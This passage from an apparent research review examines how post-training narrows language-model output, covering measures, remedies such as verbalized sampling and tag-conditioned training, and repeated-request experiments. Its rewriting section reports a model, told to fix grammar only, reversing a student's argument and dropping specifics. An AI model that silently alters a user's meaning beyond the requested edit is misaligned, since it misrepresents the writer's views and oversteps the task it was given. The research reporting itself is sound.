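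This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from a Think model and no two versions differed only in their data. The two models also ended up with almost the same amount of variety, 38% and 34%. The researchers accept that the data seems to have determined when and how sharply variety fell, but not how much was left at the end. The models that wrote the examples had also been through post-training, so some of their narrowness may have come from preference training.

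Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of data alone in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories, which covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. The fewer topics a set covered, the less varied the model's topics were afterwards. Narrow data is therefore enough to cause narrow output, even without preference training.

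The same paper reports that adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further, and that the models that fitted their fine-tuning data most closely were the least varied. In published models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models wrote less varied ones. A larger model has learned more, but it may lose variety in post-training because it can copy a narrow set of examples more exactly.

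Training on broader data has the opposite effect. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, collected many answers to each story prompt from several models and kept the ones that differed most. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30.9 out of 100 for variety in meaning after ordinary fine-tuning, and 40.1 after fine-tuning on the selected answers. Its quality score was slightly lower with the selected answers, at 41.8 compared with 43.7. Like the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, this shows that next-token training can widen a model's range as well as narrow it.

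The theory of preference training predicts a loss of variety at that stage, which fits the large loss in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest why Think did not have one. If a model's answers are all nearly alike, the better and worse answers in each training pair are also similar, so there is little for DPO to push apart. But the theory does not explain why the biggest loss came before preference training. The evidence also means that Stech was right to expect base models to be much more varied than assistants, but that preference training caused only part of the difference.

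The 93% for RL-Zero is harder to reconcile with the theory. Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse follows from maximising expected reward, and Olmo's developers used no KL penalty to limit it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, cites growing evidence that such training mostly reinforces outputs the model already favours.

RL-Zero may have kept its variety because the training changed it so little. On school mathematics problems, its versions got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. No version was trained with a reward for stories, and the AI judge rated RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. When reinforcement learning had a strong effect, it could also reduce variety. In Instruct, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same mathematics problems. The result therefore shows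 that a model can stay varied through reinforcement learning, but not that it can also become a good assistant that way.

### Fewer choices at each step

Embeddings compare finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked instead at how many options a model has as it writes. Their *branching factor* is

B = e^(average entropy per token, in nats).

This is in effect a model's perplexity on its own output, so it measures how varied that output is rather than how well the model predicts other people's writing.

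The term "branching factor" comes from picturing all possible answers as a tree that splits at every token. A tree with B branches at each step has B^N ends after N steps, so a small difference in B soon leads to a large difference in the number of possible answers.

Yang and colleagues generated 50 answers per prompt with base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks such as news writing, stories and exam questions. Post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was often greatest at the beginning of an answer, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion possible openings and the chat model about six.

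This helps explain why temperature and similar settings have so little effect on chat models, since there is almost nothing to sample from when a model has only 1.2 options.

The findings that models had fewer options at each step and that wording grew more varied can both be true, because the studies used different models and measured different things. A base model stuck in a loop produces little variety in its phrases, however many options it had before the loop began. A chat model can use a wide vocabulary in each answer even if only a few words are likely at each step.

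The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in base models as well as chat models, because each word narrows down what can follow. Yang and colleagues found that they could raise it again by inserting unexpected text. When they gave base models the first few words of a typical assistant reply, such as "Sure", the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training teaches the model to start with words that lead to continuations with little variety, which already exist in the base model, rather than fundamentally changing the model.

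If that is right, most of the base model's range should remain after training, in continuations that the chat model rarely produces. The experiment with "Sure" supports this only indirectly, because it shows that a base model can behave like a chat model but does not show the reverse.

### More predictable on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-trained models are less certain when they continue text from elsewhere, with three to four times as much entropy as when they continue their own. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. These values are equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

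Chat replies may be easier to predict than web pages, so the researchers compared chat replies with each other. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such difference. The paper calls the effect self-recognition, but the test shows only that a model's probabilities depend on which model wrote the preceding text.

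The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The researchers also followed a larger Olmo 3 model through training. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

One cause seems to be a feedback loop. In a series of tests, the researchers added a single token to a text and measured how the entropy of the next step changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

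(change in entropy) ÷ entropy ≈ a × (surprisal of the token − entropy) ÷ entropy + b.

Entropy is the average surprisal the model expects from its next token. A token more surprising than this average makes the model less certain about what follows, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. In ordinary text, a token exactly as surprising as expected had almost no effect on the model's certainty. In a chat, such a token made the model much more certain, so its next token was likely to be unsurprising too.

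The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Strengthening this pattern raised entropy, which is good evidence that the pattern is part of the cause.

A chat model also seems to settle on a subject before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey generated 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the chat model concentrated on fewer subjects than the base model did. When the researchers made a reply begin with a particular subject, such as "Haggis is", the chat model was less certain for the rest of the reply than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model became more certain, as one would expect if the subject had been undecided until those opening words.

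GPT-5.5's habit of naming Valparaíso may be a small example of the same effect. If the city is effectively settled by the end of the prompt, a decoding rule that only affects the wording of the reply comes too late to change it. However, these experiments used older models and simple prompts, and some used only Llama 3.1 70B.

### Asking for several answers at once

Attempts to restore variety also test where it was lost. If a different prompt can bring it back, post-training did not erase it. If variety returns only when the model is trained differently, the loss was avoidable, but the finished model may no longer be able to produce that variety.

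Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that variety did not recover in any task, and conclude that changing how a model generates text cannot fix the problem on its own. But in their detailed results, the final Think model's variety score rose by 80% or more on all three summarising tasks, in one case from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so much of the extra variety may have been errors. On most other tasks, the score hardly changed.

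Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method they call *verbalized sampling*. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a joke all produce the same one, about coffee that got mugged, while the new prompt produces five different jokes.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so it answers a request for a joke with one particular joke, but a request for a range of jokes with a varied set. The model generates the percentages in its reply as ordinary text rather than reading them from its real probabilities.

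The researchers collected 30 answers to each prompt and scored their variety in meaning from 0 to 100. These are averages over several commercial and open models:

| | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The paper also reports that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, people's average rating of how much two answers differed rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories.

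But most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced between 59% and 89% of the gain in the table. When a model writes its second joke, the first is already in its context, and lists rarely repeat an item.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no clear benefit from the probabilities at all. They asked models to list every answer they could think of, with or without a probability for each. Their measure adds up the quality of all the different answers and divides it by the best possible total. With 50 answers per question, the scores were:

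| | Full list | Full list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, questions with a fixed set of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, questions with a fixed set of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B, open questions | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, open questions | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' original instructions did worse than the full list in all four cases. This comparison covers only two models, both fairly old, and rewards long lists more than the tests with five answers did. Both papers can be right if the probabilities help a little with short lists of poems or stories but not with long lists of shorter answers.

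Liu and colleagues found that asking models for full lists of answers increased variety but lowered quality, and that answers got worse further down the list. For an average model on open questions, 50 separate requests produced about 14 different answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Requests for full lists produced about 28 different answers among 50, with an average quality of 3.7. In another set of questions, answers in full lists were about a third as long as those given one at a time.

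Zhang and colleagues also found that verbalized sampling somewhat reduced quality, mainly in smaller models, and that it increased variety more in larger models. A version that asked the model to think before listing its answers avoided most of the loss in quality. However, when Xu and colleagues tried the method on two small models, quality went up. For Qwen's stories, variety rose from 30.2 to 42.1 and quality from 36.1 to 42.3.

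Changing a few words brought out the variety without any retraining, so a large part of it had been suppressed rather than erased. This contradicts what Karouzos and colleagues concluded from switching off reasoning. It is less certain that the method makes different users' texts less alike. Zhang and colleagues' 30 answers came from about six lists of five, and the score combines differences within a list with differences between lists, so two people who ask for five coffee jokes might still get much the same five.

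### Changing what the training rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during reinforcement learning. From their formula for the result of perfect training, two answers end up equally likely if

R(a) + β ln π₀(a) = R(b) + β ln π₀(b).

When two answers are equally good, the one that was less likely under the starting model needs a higher reward to become as likely as the other. MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) picks a good answer that was already likely under the starting model and raises the rewards of the other good answers enough to make them equally likely after training.

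In the earlier theorem example, the standard proof started out 15 times as likely as the unusual one. With β = 0.1, MARA would add 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, to the reward for the unusual proof. With perfect training, the model would then produce the two proofs equally often. Wrong proofs get no bonus, however unusual they are. Typicality bias has the opposite effect, because it gives a bonus to answers that are already likely.

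GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more variety with no loss of quality. The method needs a way to decide which answers are good enough to get the bonus, which is easy for a proof and much harder for an essay. It also can't help with answers the model never produces during training, because they never receive a reward.

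A cruder approach is to weaken or remove the KL penalty. According to *SAGE*, this can increase the number of problems a model solves within several attempts, but it often makes training unstable and can lower the success rate on the first attempt.

MARA's results show that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce variety. They are less informative about models that have already lost it, because the method acts during training, while the model still occasionally produces the rarer answers.

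### Choosing a subject before writing

Springer and colleagues separate the choice of subject from the skill of writing about it well. Assistants need to learn that skill from their fine-tuning examples, but ordinary fine-tuning also teaches them to choose the same subjects as those examples.

Their method changes three things:

1. During base training, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, its location and the people in it. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
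2. During fine-tuning, the examples have tags too, but the training program ignores the model's predictions for them. The model learns how to answer a request given certain tags, without learning which tags to choose.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes its own tags first and then an answer to match.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and asked them for stories that began with "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the researchers calculated the average entropy of the labels. At the largest size, an ordinary base model scored 8.56. Standard fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88. The model with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the lost entropy.

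On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two fine-tuned models averaged 62.3% and 62.4%. The main extra work comes before base training, when a language model has to tag the whole training collection. The more varied writing is not always good. One sample story includes the line "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". But at the same judged quality, the model with tags produced more varied stories than standard fine-tuning did. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model.

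Another test bears on whether fine-tuning erases variety. Researchers fine-tuned an ordinary base model with tags it had never seen before. Most of the tags' benefit disappeared, even though this base model's output was as varied as any other's. A wide range of possible outputs is apparently not enough, and the model also needs a way of choosing from that range that fine-tuning leaves intact.

In the other test, the finished 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without tags. Its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, almost as low as after standard fine-tuning. The model itself had not changed, so it still had its wider range of characters and places, but it hardly used that range unless it chose its subject first.

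## Experiments that give a model the same request many times

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to that reply and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery.

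Someone who read only one continuation would see nothing odd about the bakery. Researchers can detect the repetition only by collecting many answers to the same open-ended request and measuring how alike they are. People given the same request also repeat each other, so researchers need human answers for comparison, which many studies leave out.

### How to measure likeness

**Shared words.** The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of different words they share, divided by the number that appear in either. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) prints two haiku that different models wrote about imprisonment. One begins "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine". Not counting words such as "the", the poems have 12 and 10 different words and share three, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 19, or 0.16. The measure ignores word order, so it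 gives no extra weight to the nearly identical first lines. It also misses paraphrases such as "The policeman walks him there" and "the officer offers to be his guide", which share no content words.

**Embedding similarity.** Embeddings can detect paraphrase because they represent a text's content rather than its exact words. Texts with the same content score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. But texts on the same topic score highly even if they make different points. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form, which includes length and layout. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at 0.42 for meaning and only 0.14 for form. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding program raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

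**Repeated plot elements.** A language model can also read two stories and decide whether an event in one has a counterpart in the other. Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs of plot segments that four people had also judged. GPT-4's decisions correlated at 0.85 with the human judgements, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.07 to 0.46 for measures based on wording. The method finds only the kind of repetition researchers ask about, and scoring a 500-word story takes 910 calls to a model.

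### Fifty answers to real requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The paper describes 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

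The researchers asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers, which formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.1. Any two people answering the same question in the same language would score far higher than that.

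Schaeffer and colleagues therefore sorted the original answers from 43 of the models by idea, then compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief can easily score that high. In the original experiment, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with min-p decoding, which is meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

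Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids using embeddings. Of 750 new metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original data, 90.2% did, and only 3.3% compared it to weaving. This contradicts the description of two clusters, but the metaphors still vary little, since one dominates and all the others are rare. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

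The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that matched people perfectly might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, another for a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and the third for ten unrelated words. The main comparison used seven models from different developers. Wenger and Kenett measured originality as distance in meaning from the prompt or, for the unrelated words, from each other. The difference between two respondents' answers is 1 minus their embedding similarity.

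| | Originality, models | Originality, people | Difference, models | Difference, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but answers from different models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did. Some of this similarity came from phrasing. When the researchers counted only one-word uses, the models' difference score rose to 0.71, against 0.85 for people. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the best score raised the difference score from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human level. Human answers collected before chatbots were common gave similar results, so participants' chatbot use is unlikely to explain the gap. The final version of the study,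 *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

This is better evidence than a similarity threshold, though the tests are far from ordinary writing and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Plots that keep coming back

For stories, Xu and colleagues devised the *Sui Generis* score (Latin for "of its own kind"), which measures how rarely a model repeats a plot element. It works as follows:

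1. Cut a story into short segments.
2. Give a model the first segment, then the first two, and so on, and have it write 20 alternative continuations each time.
3. For each segment of the original story, have GPT-4 check how many of the continuations contain a similar event.
4. Average the results, with more weight on continuations that started from less of the story.

If p(j) is the share of continuations that contain the event when the model has seen j segments, the score is

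score = Σ 0.9^j × [−ln p(j)] ÷ Σ 0.9^j.

The quantity −ln p is surprisal in nats, so the score is in effect the surprisal of an event instead of a word. Suppose an event in the third segment of a story appears in one of 20 continuations written after the first segment and in ten of 20 written after the second. Its surprisal is 3.00 after the first segment and 0.69 after the second, and the weighted average is 1.9.

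If no continuation contains the event, the logarithm is infinite. The highest score in the paper's examples is 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. Twenty samples can't show that an event is that rare. The score jumps from 3.00 for one match in 20 to 13.82 for none, so a story's average depends heavily on how many segments have no match.

The researchers applied the score to 100 human texts, made up of 50 stories posted on a Reddit forum by 2018 and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023. GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote their own versions from the same prompts. Human segments scored significantly higher than the models' segments in every comparison, and the gap with Llama 3 was more than six points. The ending of one human story got the top score. In that story, everyone in a block of flats finds a note under the door that reads "DUCK!", and the last neighbour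 to come out holds up a different note that reads "Goose."

All the continuations in this comparison came from models, so a high score for a human story shows only that a model would not have written it. Other people might have. To find out how much people repeat each other, the researchers would have needed 20 human continuations of each opening.

There is better evidence that the models' plots are alike. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. Events in Llama 3's stories were therefore nearly as common in GPT-4's continuations as in Llama 3's own.

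The score also correlates somewhat with what readers find surprising. Four people read nine of Llama 3's stories and rated 159 segments from 1 (expected) to 3 (surprising). The score correlated with their average rating at 0.55. Each person's ratings correlated with the average of the other three at only 0.38 to 0.49, so the score predicted the group's view at least as well as a single reader did.

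The Sui Generis score is also less sensitive to wording than perplexity. When Llama 3 paraphrased ten human-written stories, their perplexity fell by 15%, but their Sui Generis scores fell by only 4%. So a story's wording can become more predictable while its events stay about as surprising.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the score to write a better story. At each step GPT-4 produced 100 segments, and the program kept the highest-scoring one. The resulting story matched the human level when they tested it with 20 continuations. When they used 100 continuations, which can detect rarer repetitions, it scored 6.4 points below the human story written from the same prompt.

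### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton looked for repetition on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, from romance to incarceration, and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, so that the results would not depend on one way of wording the request. Sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) then each wrote a poem for every prompt, for a total of 1.13 million poems.

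The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral model. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". When each word was counted once per poem, the most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in 1,442 published poems by people.

Part of that gap comes from the size of the collections, since each model wrote about 70,000 poems. As a collection grows, new rare words keep appearing, so 1% of its different words amounts to more words and covers more of the text. The models would therefore have a higher figure even if they wrote exactly like the human poets. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would have made the comparison fairer. Matthews and Hamilton call the human figure only an approximate baseline, and note that the human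 collection has a different mix of forms and subjects and probably represents the high end of human ability.

In the same counts, the models also had a long tail of rare words and rhymes. Among rhymes no more than two lines apart, each model used between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, in roughly 10,000 to 20,000 different pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in the human poems. After seeing a small sample, the researchers had doubted whether the models could rhyme beyond a few stock pairs. They call the models "lazy" for having a large stock of words and rhymes but seldom using most of it.

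This fits the evidence that asking for several answers in one prompt also brings out variety that the models normally don't show. It is weaker evidence of poetic skill. Some of the rare words are errors, such as "donsystem" for "don't", and Ministral's include a lot of French. Others may have come from the prompts, which covered 248 subjects. The study didn't judge the quality of the poems, so it shows that a model can produce a rare word, but not that it can choose one well. It also took 70,000 poems to find these rare words, so someone who asks for a single poem will see very few of them.

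### The same few names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studies characters' names, which are easier to count than ideas. The researchers collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the stories had to include five given objects. The researchers measured the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. Skobelev and colleagues used the same kind of collision to compare models' answers with people's.

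With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%, about what one would get by drawing names evenly from a list of 14. In an average model, more than a fifth of all characters had that model's most common name. Elara, Elias and Leo were common in all four languages.

Name frequencies in the stories differed from those in birth registers. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French register, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register. The study had no human stories for comparison, and births are an imperfect substitute because novelists may reuse names more than parents do.

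Banning each model's 20 favourite names only partly solved the problem. Collisions on the models' usual names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but collisions on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. One Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. The tendency to settle on a favourite evidently doesn't depend on any particular name. The names also became stranger, with the share of English names that appear in official registers falling from 52% to 20%.

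A version of verbalized sampling worked much better, reducing collisions by 89%. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and the program picked one set at random according to those probabilities. When names the model had already overused were also rejected, the reduction rose to 95% and the collision rate fell to 0.4%.

This result helps show whether verbalized sampling makes separate users' texts less alike, which Zhang and colleagues' tests left open. It does for names, but the method has no memory of earlier requests, so some favourite names remain common. Elara was one model's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories. The improvement is limited to names. When the researchers removed the five objects from the prompt, the stories became more alike, and a prompt that warned against clichéd names made almost no difference.

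### Whether different models converge

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, report that models are becoming more alike, which reduces the variety people can get by switching between them. They used embeddings to compare 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different developers. For unusual uses of objects, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

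Qiu and colleagues dispute that this means models are becoming alike in general. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 requests, and compared them on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (distance between random pairs − distance between models) ÷ (distance between random pairs − distance within a model).

The random pairs mix different requests and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no more similar than random pairs.

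| Measure | Distance within a model | Distance between models | Distance between random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Olmo 3 family, where post-training made stories more varied in wording but less varied in meaning.

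The figure of 0.91 probably overstates the similarity, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. Random pairs of answers mostly respond to different requests, so their embeddings are very far apart, and any two answers to the same request look close by comparison. Even when measured by embeddings, answers from two different models were about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model.

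The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But the distance in sentence-by-sentence meaning rose by 9.6%, and the distance in how answers end rose by 169%. Within each model, answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. So each model's answers are becoming more repetitive, while different models are becoming more alike in general content and less alike in many details. Most of the models studied were small or inexpensive, and larger ones may behave differently.

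The poems and stories show the same mixture. All 16 poetry models overused "light", but only the Gemma models overused "plea", which appeared in 26% to 53% of their poems and in no more than 2% of any other model's. Some models used the name Elara most often, and others used Elias. A person who switches to another chatbot will probably get different phrasing and layout, but is less likely to get a different idea, since 15 models from three companies mostly compared time to a river, and GPT-4 often produced the same plot events as Llama 3.

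Preference training may contribute to this shared content. Qiu and colleagues followed two sets of models through post-training and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after DPO.

### Why likeness is not a measure of information

An answer can resemble a thousand others and still surprise its reader, as with the story openings about the ferry and its goats. Wenger and Kenett's results fit this, since the models' answers were much more alike than people's but, taken one at a time, about as original.

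GPT-4 sends Kafka's traveller down the second street on the left in half of its continuations. A reader who knows this gets one bit of information from that direction, but someone who reads a single continuation may find it as unexpected as any other direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why studies disagree about the creativity of language models, since a story that seems new to someone who has read few of a model's stories can seem banal to someone who has read many.

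Making texts less alike does not necessarily make each one better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers compare ordinary stories with stories from their most effective method for varying names. A majority of the readers agreed on which story was more creative in ten pairs, and they chose the ordinary story in seven of those. Ten pairs are too few to show a real preference, but there is no sign in them that a rarer name made a story more creative.

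## Experiments in which a model rewrites a person's text

Rewriting is the most direct test of semantic ablation because researchers can compare the model's version with the original and see which details are missing. They can't do this when a model writes a story from scratch, since there is no earlier version.

The following pair of sentences is invented, to illustrate what such a comparison can find:

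> Before: My uncle Tomasz sold the Skoda for 900 zloty in March and walked the nine kilometres to the clinic until his knee went.
>
> After: Facing financial hardship, my uncle made the difficult decision to sell his car, often walking long distances to receive medical care.

| Original | Polished version |
|---|---|
| Tomasz | no name |
| the Skoda | his car |
| 900 zloty | no price |
| in March | no date |
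| nine kilometres | long distances |
| the clinic | medical care |
| until his knee went | no injury |
| no reason for the sale | financial hardship |

The polished sentence omits four details and generalises three others. It also adds a reason for the sale that the writer never gave. If "long distances" could mean any whole number of kilometres from 5 to 20, all equally likely, replacing "nine" loses 4 bits of information.

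Two common measures would miss most of this. A program that compares content would find that in both sentences an uncle sells a car and walks to get treatment. The *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total, rises from 21/23 (0.91) to 20/21 (0.95) because the original uses "the" three times.

### Essays that changed their argument

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to compare each model's revision with the student's. Their five kinds of prompt asked for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, a completed essay or an expanded one.

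The researchers converted every draft into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, to an area of the map that contained no human essay. The essays moved furthest when the models completed or expanded them, but they still moved far when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

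The models also replaced far more words than the students did. Vocabulary change was scored on a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their vocabularies diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when prompted to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When asked for a general revision, they used more positive and more negative words, so they did not make the essays emotionally flat.

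Some changes reversed what a student had written. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. Other changes removed specifics. One student compared the technology to something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini's expanded version mentioned only "futuristic fiction".

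The experts could ask for new claims or evidence in their comments, which conflicts with a request to correct only grammar. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments limited the common shift. A more serious problem is that the map can't separate meaning from tone, so an essay that loses its pronouns and gains adjectives will probably move even if its argument stays the same. The examples are better evidence than the map that meaning changed, but they don't show how often this happens.

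In another experiment in the same paper, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it write much of the essay. A language model then sorted the essays by the position they took. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the 27 heavy users than among the people who wrote without AI.

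Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the group without AI. Light users' essays and ratings resembled that group's. Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write, which would explain some of the neutral essays.

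Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional writing, using peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human review and one fully generated one, so that differences between papers could not affect the comparison. The average score was 4.13 for human reviews and 4.43 for generated ones, a difference of 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point.

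The reviews also differed in their criteria. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, and generated reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work. There are no original texts to compare the generated reviews with, since nobody knows what the reviewers who used AI would have written themselves, and those reviewers may have been more lenient anyway.

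### More uniform writing

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts across three linked studies. In one experiment, three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The prompts were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text".

The researchers gave each text a complexity score based on its sentence structure and the variety of its vocabulary. They then calculated the *variance* of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A lower variance means that the texts are more alike in complexity. These are the results for two of the prompts:

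| | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
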